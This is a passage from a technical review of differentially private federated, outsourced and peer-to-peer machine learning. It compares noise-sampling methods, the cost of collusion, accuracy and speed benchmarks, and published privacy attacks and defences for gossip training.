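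The servers can sample the noise jointly, so that no party knows its value. Each server picks a secret random number from 0 to 99, and they add these numbers on shares, modulo 100. The total is uniformly random as long as at least one server chose honestly. The servers then convert the total, still on shares, into a draw from a bell curve and add it to the result. This gives the accuracy of central DP without a trusted party, but the conversion takes time.

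All these arrangements also need the servers to handle the noise correctly. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a design in which three servers generate the noise, combine it with the users' updates, and then compare fingerprints of the new model. The design uses replicated sharing, so if one server alters a share, its result no longer matches the others' and training stops.

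### How collusion raises the noise

With partial noise, users who collude can remove some of the noise, which the other two arrangements prevent. In federated learning, every user sees the noisy sum in the form of the updated model and knows its own share of the noise, so colluding users can subtract their shares from the sum.

Suppose $n$ users each add noise with variance $v$, so that the sum has variance $nv$. If $t$ of them collude and subtract their own noise, a variance of $(n-t)v$ remains. That remainder must still reach the target $\sigma^2$, which gives the collusion rule stated by Capano and colleagues:

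$$(n-t)\,v \ge \sigma^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{n-t}$$

Everyone else then sees a sum with more noise than the target, by a factor of $n/(n-t)$. For 100 users, the rule gives these amounts:

| Colluding users allowed for, t | Variance each user adds | Total variance | Typical size of the noise, compared with central DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ² | σ² | 1 |
| 50 | 0.02σ² | 2σ² | 1.4 |
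| 99 | σ² | 100σ² | 10 |

With $t = 99$, each user trusts nobody else and adds the full amount of noise, which is essentially local DP. The total noise rises slowly until nearly all users are assumed to collude. Allowing for one curious user adds only 1% to the variance, and allowing for half the users doubles it. Even so, most of the federated systems in the review that add noise to gradients don't allow for collusion, so their stated ε doesn't hold against a participant who subtracts its own noise.

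When users drop out, their noise is missing from the sum. To allow for $s$ dropouts as well, the denominator becomes $n-(t+s)$. If the 100 users prepare for 50 colluders and 20 dropouts, each must add noise with variance $\sigma^2/30$. If nobody drops out, the sum has 3.3 times the target variance. Users who secretly leave out their noise have the same effect as users who subtract it, so they count towards $t$ unless everyone has to prove that they added noise.

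When only one noise source can be assumed honest, the rule gives less total noise if there are fewer sources. If two servers each add noise with the full variance $\sigma^2$, the result stays private even if one server subtracts its own noise, and the total variance is only twice the target. A hundred users who want protection with only one honest participant must each add the full $\sigma^2$, which brings the total to a hundred times the target. The two-server design, however, requires users to trust that at least one of the servers is honest.

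Another remedy is to stop users from knowing which noise they added. In one protocol from the review, each user encrypts several candidate noise values, and a server shuffles and distributes them. Each user then adds one of the values it received without being able to read it. Colluding users no longer know exactly what to subtract, so the others need to add less extra noise. The encrypted lists require so much computation and network traffic that only systems that add noise once, to the finished model, use this method.

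### Why the noise comes in whole numbers

Masks hide a number completely only in arithmetic that wraps around, as in the example with two digits, so users have to turn their updates into whole numbers before masking them. Each user could add ordinary Gaussian noise first and round afterwards, but the sum of the rounded numbers would differ from the rounded sum, and the usual privacy proof would not apply. Ordinary noise can also leak information on real computers, because they can store only some of the real numbers. The gaps can make certain results possible only for certain inputs, so an attacker who sees such a result can rule out the other inputs.

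Designers therefore draw the noise from distributions over whole numbers. The discrete Gaussian is a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, so the probability of $k$ is proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) built a complete system around it in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. Each user's device processes its update in four steps.

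1. It clips the update to a maximum length and divides every entry by a small grid step.
2. It mixes the entries with a random rotation, which the server can undo later, so that no single entry is very large.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. The rounded value is then right on average.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise to each entry and reduces the result modulo a fixed number.

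A coarse grid step causes larger rounding errors, while a fine one makes the whole numbers larger, so their sum may wrap around. With two digits, for example, a server that reads results as numbers from −49 to 50 would mistake a total of 60 for −40. A larger modulus prevents this but makes every message longer. In their experiments, Kairouz and colleagues essentially matched the accuracy of central DP with fewer than 16 bits per entry. At 16 bits, an update to a model with ten million parameters takes up 20 megabytes, half its size at the usual four bytes per parameter.

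Ordinary Gaussian shares add up to an exact Gaussian, but discrete Gaussian shares add up to something slightly different. Kairouz and colleagues account for the difference with a correction that increases the privacy loss:

$$\tau = 10\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 k/(k+1)}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of one user's noise, measured in grid steps. For 10,000 users and $s = 2$, the correction is below $10^{-16}$, which is negligible. For $s = 0.5$, it is over 700, and the proof no longer gives a useful guarantee. Adding users lowers $s$, because each user then adds a smaller share of the noise. A finer grid raises $s$ but also makes the numbers longer.

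Skellam noise avoids the problem because Skellam shares add up to exact Skellam noise, however small each share is. It is the difference between two independent Poisson counts (the number of random events in a fixed time, such as calls to a switchboard in an hour). When 10,000 users each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the provable bound on the privacy loss is about a million times lower for Skellam than for the discrete Gaussian, according to work cited by Capano and colleagues. Capano and colleagues recommend Skellam for partial noise because it matches the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise at 16 bits and common software libraries already support it.

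Some encryption schemes already produce noise that can be used for DP. In schemes based on the learning with errors problem, each user's mask contains a small random error that makes the scheme hard to break. Decryption normally removes these errors, but one system in the review draws them from a discrete Gaussian and leaves them in the sum as the DP noise.

### Why joint sampling is slow

A phone can draw a random number from a bell curve in well under a millisecond. Under MPC, the servers have to compute every step on shares. A common recipe, the Box–Muller method, turns two uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, into Gaussian noise:

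$$\psi_1 = \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2), \qquad \psi_2 = \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2)$$

The logarithm, square root, sine and cosine each take a long chain of multiplications, and therefore many rounds of messages.

Discrete noise takes longer still. The usual methods propose a value, accept it with a certain probability, and try again if they reject it. The number of attempts can reveal the noise. For example, the standard method for Poisson counts repeats a loop once more for each additional event, so anyone who times the program learns the count. Under MPC, the servers therefore always run a fixed number of attempts, large enough that at least one almost certainly succeeds. Capano and colleagues used ten attempts for the discrete Gaussian, and all ten failed less than once in a million runs.

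They timed joint sampling between machines in Frankfurt and California, over a 74-megabit-per-second link with a delay of 288 milliseconds. The times below are in seconds for one run, including the offline phase. A run produces one Laplace value, two Gaussian values or one discrete Gaussian value.

| Protocol | Laplace (one value) | Gaussian (two values) | Discrete Gaussian (one value) |
|---|---|---|---|
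| Three servers, Shamir sharing, semi-honest | 6.2 | 18.6 | 233 |
| Three servers, Shamir sharing, malicious | 7.4 | 18.8 | 262 |
| Two servers, Mascot, malicious | 34.9 | 107 | 1,638 |

Mascot, a protocol for the dishonest-majority setting, is the slowest of the three. Skellam noise was the worst choice here, although it is the best for partial noise. The method failed for large amounts of noise, so the servers had to add up 1,542 smaller draws, which took about 20 minutes even on a local network.

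Multiplying these times by the number of parameters in a model would overestimate the time needed to generate its noise. With semi-honest Shamir sharing, each server sends only about 0.3 megabytes to produce the two Gaussian values, which takes a small fraction of a second on this link. The servers spend almost all of the 18.6 seconds waiting for replies, and they could draw many values during the same wait. In a training test on a local network, the noise for a whole round took 2.9 seconds.

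Running work in parallel helps much less with Mascot, because the protocol transfers so much data. A single discrete Gaussian value requires about 3.2 gigabytes of traffic per server, which would take nearly six minutes to transfer on the Frankfurt link even without delay.

Better sampling methods are reducing this overhead. Fu and Wang (2024) compared several protocols for drawing 4,096 discrete Laplace or Gaussian values and found that a poor choice can make sampling very slow. Franzese, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning*, replace the repeated attempts with tables. The servers look up a secret random position in tables that approximate the distribution, so they never compute its formula. With 16 parties, one discrete Gaussian value takes 0.06 seconds and 11.6 megabytes of traffic in total, and the method is 230 times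 faster than the best earlier one.

At that rate, a model with 1,000 parameters would need a minute and 11.6 gigabytes of traffic for the noise in every training step. This is practical for a small model, or for a larger one that gets its noise only once, after training. Adding noise only at the end works for simple models such as logistic regression, where one can calculate how much a single record can change the finished parameters. Nobody can usefully calculate this for a neural network, so its noise has to go into every step. Partial noise is therefore still the practical choice for large federated models, and its accuracy depends on how many participants might collude.

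## How do the combinations compare in the same test?

Published systems use such different models, data and hardware that their figures are hard to compare. Capano and colleagues therefore ran the main combinations on one task, training a small neural network to recognise the digits in MNIST and the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Each dataset has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. They say the network has about 90,000 parameters, although the exact count they give is 79,510.

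For federated learning, 1,000 clients held 60 images each, and 100 clients were drawn per round. For outsourced learning, two servers trained on shares of the whole collection in batches of 500. The private runs had an ε of 1, 3 or 8, with δ = 0.00001.

### What each arrangement does to accuracy

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Arrangement | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 3 | MNIST, ε = 8 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 |
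|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP without cryptography | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Outsourced, jointly sampled noise | 95.6 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 82.7 |
| Outsourced, partial noise, one of two servers may collude | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 82.5 |
| Federated, jointly sampled noise | 87.1 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Federated, partial noise, half the clients may collude | 80.0 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 69.5 |
| Federated, local DP | 39.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 16.7 |
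| Federated, partial noise, all but one may collude | 15.2 | 47.5 | 72.7 | 13.1 |

Ordinary training, with neither DP nor cryptography, reached 96.6% accuracy on MNIST. Central DP at ε = 1 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Moving the same training onto secret shares lowered it by another 0.2, about what one would expect from fixed-point numbers and approximated functions. With two servers, who draws the noise hardly affects accuracy, because allowing for one colluding server doubles the noise variance but takes off only 0.2 points more.

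Without noise, federated learning reached 92.3%, 4.3 points below ordinary training. Adding noise lowered this by another 5.2 points, compared with 0.8 in central training. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. A federated round combines 100 updates, while an outsourced step combines 500 gradients, so the noise in federated learning is spread over fewer contributions. Each client also takes part in one round in ten, whereas each image enters only one outsourced step in 120, so random sampling protects the clients less.

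Partial noise loses a further 7.1 points if half the clients may collude, because the total noise variance doubles. The loss shrinks to 2.3 points at ε = 8, because there is less noise to begin with.

The 15.2% accuracy in the bottom row is close to guessing. With 99 possible colluders, the sum has 100 times the noise variance it needs. Capano and colleagues report that this exceeds the total noise under local DP, which is why the result is worse than local DP, even though local DP uses no cryptography. But they don't give the noise level of their local runs, and the order reverses on MNIST at ε = 8. Tuning also affects the results. At ε = 3, raising the clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered this arrangement's accuracy by 17 points. It is safer to conclude only that partial noise is a poor choice for anyone who expects nearly everyone to collude.

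A larger dataset makes collusion much less damaging. Capano and colleagues also simulated 100 servers training a network of 6.6 million parameters on 814,255 handwritten characters, again as outsourced training. At ε = 1, accuracy stayed roughly level until 90 of the 100 servers were allowed to collude, and fell by about 10 points when 99 were.

### Why DP slows outsourced training so much

Accuracy favours outsourced learning, but speed favours federated learning by a wide margin. These are the times in seconds for one batch or round:

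| Training | Federated, 100 clients with 60 images each | Outsourced, two servers with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| No DP, several images at a time | 0.19 | 6.49 |
| No DP, one image at a time | 0.22 | 628 |
| DP with partial noise | 0.25 | 1,237 |
| DP with jointly sampled noise | 3.11 | 1,239 |

Almost all the extra time in the outsourced column comes from clipping. Without DP, the servers process 128 images at once and need only the gradient of the whole batch. DP-SGD has to shrink each image's gradient separately, and the simple way to get separate gradients is to process one image at a time, which takes 500 passes through the network instead of four. A pass takes about 1.3 seconds for one image and 1.6 seconds for 128, because the servers spend most of a small pass waiting for messages, so the total rises from 6.5 seconds to 628. The clipping itself requires a square root, a division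 and a comparison on shares, which roughly doubles the total.

At 1,237 seconds per batch, one pass over the 60,000 images would take 41 hours. Without DP it would take 13 minutes.

Federated clients clip unencrypted gradients on their own machines. With DP, computing the gradients takes 13 times as long as without it, but still only 0.06 seconds. Sending and adding up the encrypted updates takes about three quarters of the round's time.

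Jointly sampled noise has the opposite pattern. It adds a negligible two seconds or so to an outsourced batch but makes a federated round 12 times longer, which Capano and colleagues call impractical. That seems too harsh for a model this small, since 100 rounds would still take about five minutes and the model gains seven points over partial noise when half the clients collude. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the noise would take about six minutes per round for a model with ten million, and the objection would be fair.

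The paper gives several speed ratios that seem to contradict one another until one looks at what each compares.

| Ratio in the paper | Slower case | Faster case | Ratio of the measured times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Outsourced with DP | Outsourced without DP, one image at a time | 2.0 |
| 30 | Outsourced without DP | Federated without DP | 34 |
| 100 | Outsourced without DP, one image at a time | Outsourced without DP, 128 at a time | 97 |
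| 200 | Outsourced with DP | Outsourced without DP, 128 at a time | 191 |
| 10,000 | Outsourced with DP | Federated with DP | 4,900 |

The 200-fold slowdown from naive clipping therefore applies to training on shares, not to DP-SGD in general. The paper also reports that outsourced training can be 1,000 times slower than training on readable data. The closest matching figures are 6.45 seconds for the servers to compute a batch's gradient and 0.0047 seconds for one federated client, a ratio of about 1,400.

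These ratios don't account for the amount of data. A federated round covers 6,000 images, while an outsourced batch covers 500. Private outsourced training took about 60,000 times as long per image as federated training, although federated training had 100 clients working in parallel.

### A shortcut that MPC still lacks

Software for readable data avoids most of the cost of clipping. *Ghost clipping* finds the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) explains. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example consists of every input multiplied by every error signal. Its length is therefore the length of the list of inputs, $a_i$, times the length of the list of error signals, $e_i$:

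$$\lVert g_i \rVert = \lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert$$

For the patient with two illnesses who stayed five days, for example, the inputs are 2 for the illnesses and 1 for the bias, a list of length 2.24. The error signal is −6, which has length 6. Multiplying the two lengths gives 13.4, the length of the gradient (−12, −6).

The software can then use these lengths to scale each example's contribution while still processing the whole batch together. Ghost clipping needs two backward passes through the model. A later technique called book-keeping needs one and makes private training almost as fast as ordinary training, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

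Capano and colleagues found no version of either technique for MPC. The formula doesn't obviously rule one out, since the servers can already multiply, add and take roots on shares. If ghost clipping worked in MPC as it does on readable data, most of the 100-fold slowdown from losing batching would disappear. Until someone builds it, 1,237 seconds is better read as the time a simple implementation takes than as a limit on how fast MPC can be.

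### Whether other experiments agree

Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient Secure and Private Multi-Party Deep Learning*, trained the same 79,510-parameter network between two parties, with different MPC software. A private batch of 500 took 1,752 seconds, compared with 1,237 in the test by Capano and colleagues, despite a faster connection. The connection carried 1 gigabyte a second with a delay of 1 millisecond, while the "local" network of Capano and colleagues had a delay of nearly 28 milliseconds. A better network therefore doesn't by itself make this kind of training quick. Each batch in the test by Das and colleagues required half a terabyte of traffic, which takes over eight minutes to send at 1 gigabyte a second.

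Their accuracy results also agree. At ε = 0.59 on MNIST, ordinary DP-SGD scored 90.7% and two parties with partial noise scored 90.6%. With ten parties, nine of whom might collude, the score was 87.8%. The cost was higher on the health records of 253,680 people, where the task was to predict diabetes. Ordinary DP-SGD scored 86.0% there, and the two-party version 82.7%. (They measured accuracy on readable data, using arithmetic that matches the MPC version bit for bit.)

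The two papers differ most on the overhead of jointly sampled noise. Das and colleagues estimate that it would need 84 terabytes of traffic and at least 24 hours for every training step, while Capano and colleagues measured about three seconds. Both figures can be right because they are for different kinds of noise. Capano and colleagues measured ordinary Gaussian noise in fixed-point arithmetic, whereas the 84-terabyte estimate is based on an older protocol for discrete Gaussian noise that uses about a gigabyte per value. The table method of Franzese and colleagues would cut the total to about 0.9 terabytes at their 16-party rate, which is still more traffic than the training itself uses. Jointly sampled noise therefore has low overhead in outsourced learning only if the designer accepts the ordinary Gaussian. Das and colleagues avoid the problem by having each party draw its own discrete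 noise, which took five seconds per step.

Local DP is also weaker on other kinds of data. *Private Computation Space* (2026) tested federated learning on farm data. In one task, noise added by trusted hardware as it combined the updates left a usable model, while local noise gave a worse model than a single site could train alone. In a second task, local DP could approach the accuracy of pooled training, but only with a much larger ε. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), where organisations hold different facts about the same people, adding noise to combined statistics under MPC gave clearly better models than adding it before anything left the organisations.

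The central comparison's numbers may not carry over fully to real hospitals, which treat different patients, because Capano and colleagues split the images evenly at random. Uneven data can badly reduce the accuracy of methods that average models. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that averaged three digit classifiers, each trained separately by a different party. The averaged model scored 89.5% when each party had a random third of the data and 50.6% when each had mostly different digits. Averaging only once is a harsher test than federated learning, which averages again after every round, but the result suggests that the 87.1% in the central comparison is optimistic for uneven data. Uneven data is less of a risk for outsourced learning, because the servers draw their batches from all parties' combined records.

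The federated results also depended on careful tuning. At ε = 1, a clipping limit of 0.3 gave 87.1% and a limit of 4 gave 20.4%. Five local steps per round gave 87.1% after 100 rounds, while a single step reached only 80.8% after 1,000. On real private data, testing each setting would use up some of the privacy budget.

These tests differ most from current practice in model size. Even the network of 397,510 parameters that Das and colleagues tested is tiny by today's standards, and it took 6,340 seconds per batch, 3.6 times as long as the network one fifth the size. Their diabetes model had 3,074 parameters and took 106 seconds per batch of 500. At that rate, five passes over 200,000 patients would take about two and a half days, which would be acceptable for the twenty hospitals.

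### Extracting features before encryption

The remedy with the best results so far is to have the servers train a smaller part of the model. In PEA, a system by Ruan and colleagues, each party first runs its own readable data through a public, pretrained network. The network turns each image or text into features, a list of numbers that summarise its content. The parties send shares of these features to the servers, which train only a logistic regression on them. The public network was not trained on the private data, so it needs no noise.

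A further step shortens the encrypted part. Each party trains a small private model on its own data, using ε = 0.25 of a total budget of 2. The servers combine these models on shares and start joint training from the result, with the remaining ε = 1.75.

PEA still clips every example, but clips a whole batch at once. On a local network, computing 128 inverse square roots took 30 milliseconds, compared with 28 for one. The servers compute them with a short polynomial, and a rounding error could leave a gradient slightly too long, which would break the privacy guarantee. Ruan and colleagues therefore shift the polynomial down slightly, so that any error shortens the gradient too much. For example, with a limit of 3, a gradient of length 3.46 is clipped to 2.99.

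PEA was tested with three servers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2, it reached 89.0% accuracy in under 7 minutes, and a second implementation reached 88.2% in 55 minutes. CryptGPU, an MPC system that runs on GPUs, took more than 16 hours to train a full neural network to the same accuracy without DP. Encryption had almost no effect on PEA's accuracy, since the same private training on unencrypted features also reached 89.0%.

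The public network accounts for most of the accuracy. When the servers trained the same kind of simple model on raw pixels, accuracy was more than 60 points lower. Hospitals can expect similar gains only if a public model already handles their kind of data well, which is more likely for doctors' notes or X-rays than for an unusual laboratory test.

Cooperating also improved the parties' results in this test. At ε = 2, ten parties together reached 88.1%, while one party alone with a tenth of the data reached 83.4%. With three parties, the gain was only one or two points. At ε = 0.25, where noise matters more, ten parties gained eight points.

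PEA also did better than federated training. On the same CIFAR-10 features, the discrete Gaussian system of Kairouz and colleagues scored 53.3% at ε = 5 and did not converge at ε = 2. But that system had 500 clients, while PEA had only three parties.

PEA's true ε may be above 2, as Capano and colleagues' review implies, because its servers shuffle the data instead of drawing each batch independently. Each of the three parties adds noise with half the target variance, which is exactly what the collusion rule requires if one of them may subtract its share. PEA assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that most of them don't collude.

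### Which arrangement suits which constraint

Accuracies in the table are for MNIST at ε = 1 unless it says otherwise.

| Constraint | Arrangement | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Many phones, at least half of them honest | Federated, partial noise | 80.0%, and 0.25 seconds per round in the test |
| Many clients may collude, the model is small, and independent servers are available | Federated, jointly sampled noise | 87.1%, and about 3 seconds per round |
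| The same, but the model is large and one party can stay away from all results | Federated, noise from a semi-trusted server | Accuracy of central DP for about 10% more time; no protection against that party if it ever sees the model |
| A few institutions with a small model, or data owners who cannot stay online | Outsourced, partial noise from each server | 95.4%, but about 20 minutes per batch of 500 |
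| Images or text that a public model already handles well | Local feature extraction, then outsourced training | 89.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, in 7 minutes |
| No trust in any server or other participant | Local DP | 39.6%; usable only with a much larger ε or far more people |

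## Can users train together without any server?

Users can train without a server by working peer to peer, also called gossip training. Averaging alone protects them poorly, although supporters often claim that this method is more private than federated learning because no single party collects everyone's updates. Neighbours see each other's models and can often work out what more distant users sent. With the right kind of noise, gossip training can approach the accuracy of central DP.

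### How gossip spreads a model

In the usual algorithm, each user $v$ takes a training step on their own data, sends the result to their neighbours, and averages what they receive with their own model. If $N(v)$ contains $v$ and its neighbours, round $t$ is

$$\theta_v^{t+1/2} = \theta_v^{t} - \eta \nabla L_v(\theta_v^{t}), \qquad \theta_v^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \theta_u^{t+1/2}$$

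Suppose four hospitals form a ring in which A talks to B and D, and C also talks to B and D. Each hospital's model has one parameter. The table leaves out further training to show only the averaging.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

The average stays at 9, and the typical distance from it shrinks to a third of its previous value each round. Larger rings converge much more slowly. With twenty hospitals, the most persistent differences take about 21 rounds to halve.

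More links speed this up but require more messages. Twenty hospitals in a ring send 40 models per round, the same number that travel to and from the server in federated learning. They send 80 if each has four neighbours, and 380 if each sends its model to all the others.

### What neighbours can work out

Hospital A receives no messages from C, yet it can calculate C's starting value. A knows its own starting value, 3, and receives B's, which is 6. In the next round B sends 6 again, and A knows that this is the average of all three starting values. So $(3 + 6 + C)/3 = 6$, and C started at 9.

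In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) turned this calculation into a general attack. Every message gives the attacker one linear equation in the other users' private values. An attacker who knows the network and its averaging weights can solve the equations and predict before the run whose values will leak. In one example, two colluding nodes recovered all but two of the network's values in three rounds.

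Real training is harder to attack, because every local step adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues therefore assume that a user's gradients resemble one another from round to round. They estimate the gradients and pass them to an existing gradient inversion attack. A single honest-but-curious node could often reconstruct the data of many others, including some many links away. Secure aggregation within each neighbourhood doesn't stop the attack, because the sums it reveals are also linear equations.

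Attacks are easier for direct neighbours. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, mostly in networks of 32 or 36 users. They compared gossip with federated learning when the models were equally overfitted. Until the users' models converged, a gossip participant was better at membership inference than a federated participant, who sees only the average of all updates.

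This happens because a user's model mostly reflects nearby data. In a chain of five users, the fifth user's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/54, while the second user's has a weight of 1/2. More links mix the data faster, but they also give an attacker more separate models to compare. If the attacker is linked to all of a victim's neighbours, it can compute the model the victim started its last step from, subtract it, and obtain the exact gradient. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 16.

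A dishonest, well-connected participant can also choose a neighbour's next model, just as a malicious federated server can. Suppose A were also linked to C, and so knew that B was about to average its own 6 with C's 9 and whatever A sends. To make the result 20, A would send 45, because $(45 + 6 + 9)/3 = 20$. With a full model, A can plant parameters that make B's next gradient reveal far more about B's records.

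Even if neighbours use secure aggregation, an attacker with two nodes can isolate a victim's contribution. The attacker arranges for the two nodes to have the same neighbours except for the victim, then subtracts one sum from the other. On an open network, one person can run both nodes under fake (Sybil) identities. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that gossip can match the privacy of federated learning only when every user is linked to every other, and that it then uses more resources than training through a server.

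Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, object that this comparison assumes an honest server, but a main reason to use gossip is the lack of one. They calculated how much an average attacker learns about another user's gradient. A curious federated server without secure aggregation learns most, followed by a gossip neighbour without secure aggregation, a gossip neighbour with it, and a server that sees only the secure sum. Gradient inversion on ten clients' images gave the same order. They also distrust the membership test behind the earlier findings, because a second test gave inconsistent results.

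Both sides can be right. In a ring of twenty hospitals, a curious hospital can read only its two neighbours' updates, while a curious server could read all twenty. But each update in the ring goes to two hospitals instead of one server. The formula used by Ji and colleagues also counts only what neighbours send directly, so it leaves out the leaks from distant users that El Mrini and colleagues found.

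A different algorithm may leak less. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) analyses methods that reveal sums over the network and changes in a user's gradient, but not the gradient itself. For simple models, these methods leaked about as much as federated learning without secure aggregation, but they leaked less for deep networks. Users still need to add noise to get a limit on leakage that holds against every attack.

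### Counting only what each user sees

Local DP assumes that an attacker reads every message. In a gossip network, most participants read only a few. Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, built this into a weaker guarantee called network DP. For any two users $u$ and $v$, and any datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ only in $u$'s data, it requires

$$\Pr[O_v(M(D_1)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[O_v(M(D_2)) \in S] + \delta$$

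Here $O_v$ stands for all the messages that $v$ sends or receives. This is a user-level guarantee.

Suppose 2,000 users in a ring pass along a running total, and each adds their own value. The first user also adds enough noise to protect one person. The total now contains this noise, so the next 1,998 users can add their true values. Over many passes, the total has about 45 times less noise than under local DP, where every user adds noise each time. But if a user's two neighbours collude, they can subtract the total that user received from the total that user passed on, which reveals the user's exact value unless that user added noise.

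A safer version sends the total, or a model, to a random user each time. When $c$ of the $n$ users collude, the rest have roughly the protection of a network with $n/c$ honest users. Cyffers and Bellet tested this version by training logistic regression on housing data divided among 2,000 users. At ε = 1 and ε = 10, with δ = 10⁻⁶, its accuracy almost matched that of central DP. Training under local DP failed to converge at ε = 1.

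*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to gossip, with a separate ε for each pair of users. Every user adds noise to their value, and the network then averages as usual. By the time a value reaches a distant user, it has mixed with many other people's values and noise. How much this helps depends on the shape of the network. The table shows how the squared error grows relative to central DP, leaving out constants and logarithms.

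| Network of $n$ users | Error relative to central DP | For 2,048 users |
|---|---|---|
| Expander (few links per user, but short paths) | 1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional grid | $\sqrt{n}$ | 45 |
| Ring | $n$ | 2,048 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | $n$ | 2,048 |
| Local DP on any network | $n$ | 2,048 |

A fully linked network gains nothing in this version because all users are neighbours. If random pairs take turns averaging instead, the fully linked network does as well as an expander.

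These results are for a fixed average privacy loss over all pairs of users, and Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that an average is not a proper guarantee. A user's direct neighbours may still learn as much as under local DP. That might suit a social network, where people trust their friends more than strangers, but it suits hospitals poorly if their neighbours are competitors. Changing the links after every training step spreads the loss more evenly. In tests with 2,000 and 4,000 users, this improved on local DP for every pair measured.

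Better privacy accounting has since reduced the noise this approach needs. In *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that travels at random between users. They calculated when it is likely to first reach a given user, and used f-DP in place of an older, looser privacy measure. The table shows test accuracy (%) on MNIST for 256 users with 64 images each and δ = 10⁻⁵.

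| Network | ε | Older accounting | Older accounting with exact arrival times | f-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | 10 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Fully linked | 5 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 86.9 |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| Expander | 5 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 79.2 |

The 14.5-point gain in the bottom row comes entirely from a more exact calculation. But the stated ε covers only what one chosen user learns about another, and it would be larger for an attacker who controls several users.

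*A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (2026) also adapts pairwise guarantees to radio networks. The combined noise of all a device's neighbours hides each neighbour's contribution, so the ε for a pair of devices depends on transmission power and signal strength. Each ε covers a single round.

### Noise that neighbours cancel

Neighbours can avoid relying on unread messages if they share secrets. Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues (2024), in *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning*, describe a method called DECOR. As with the pairwise masks in secure aggregation, each pair of neighbours shares a random seed and adds noise that cancels, but here the noise is Gaussian. Each user also adds a little noise of their own. User $i$ therefore trains with

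$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i + \sum_{j} z_{ij} + z_i, \qquad z_{ij} = -z_{ji}$$

where $g_i$ is the clipped gradient and $j$ runs over the neighbours. The shared noise $z_{ij}$ protects the messages until it cancels. The private noise $z_i$ remains and protects the average.

Without a server to add everything up at once, the noise takes several rounds to cancel. When A averages its model with those of B and D, the noise it shares with them cancels immediately. The noise that B and D share with C remains until later rounds, while new training steps add more. Earlier protocols used cancelling noise to compute a single average. Allouah and colleagues proved that the remaining noise also stays limited during training, and that its effect fades as the number of rounds grows.

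The private noise needs only about $1/n$ of the variance required under local DP. The amount of shared noise needed depends on how well the network is connected. By their formula for an outside eavesdropper, each pair in a ring of 16 needs shared noise with 6.6 times the variance of local DP, and in a ring of 1,000, about 25,000 times. In theory, the final accuracy still matches central DP on any connected network, but a long ring may need an impractical number of rounds to reach it.

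The experiments used 16 users in a ring, a grid and a fully connected network. On MNIST, at the smallest budget tested, local DP was almost ten points less accurate than central DP, while DECOR on the ring or the grid was within one point of central DP. The stated ε applies to an eavesdropper who reads every message but knows none of the seeds.

Curious participants are harder to guard against because they know some of the seeds. If a user has only one neighbour, that neighbour can subtract all of the user's shared noise. In the ring of four, B and D can do the same to A if they collude. The private noise that remains is far too small to protect A's gradient. The network therefore has to stay connected after the colluding users are removed. Li and colleagues show that with $q$ colluders, only the private noise of the other $n - q$ users counts. Partial noise in federated learning needs the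 same adjustment.

Designers can also tailor the noise to the network. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) accounts for the averaging weights when choosing how to correlate different users' noise.

### When a neighbour disappears

If B drops out after A has sent its noisy model, B never sends the noise that would cancel A's, so A's noise stays in the average. Federated systems correct this through the server, which a gossip network lacks.

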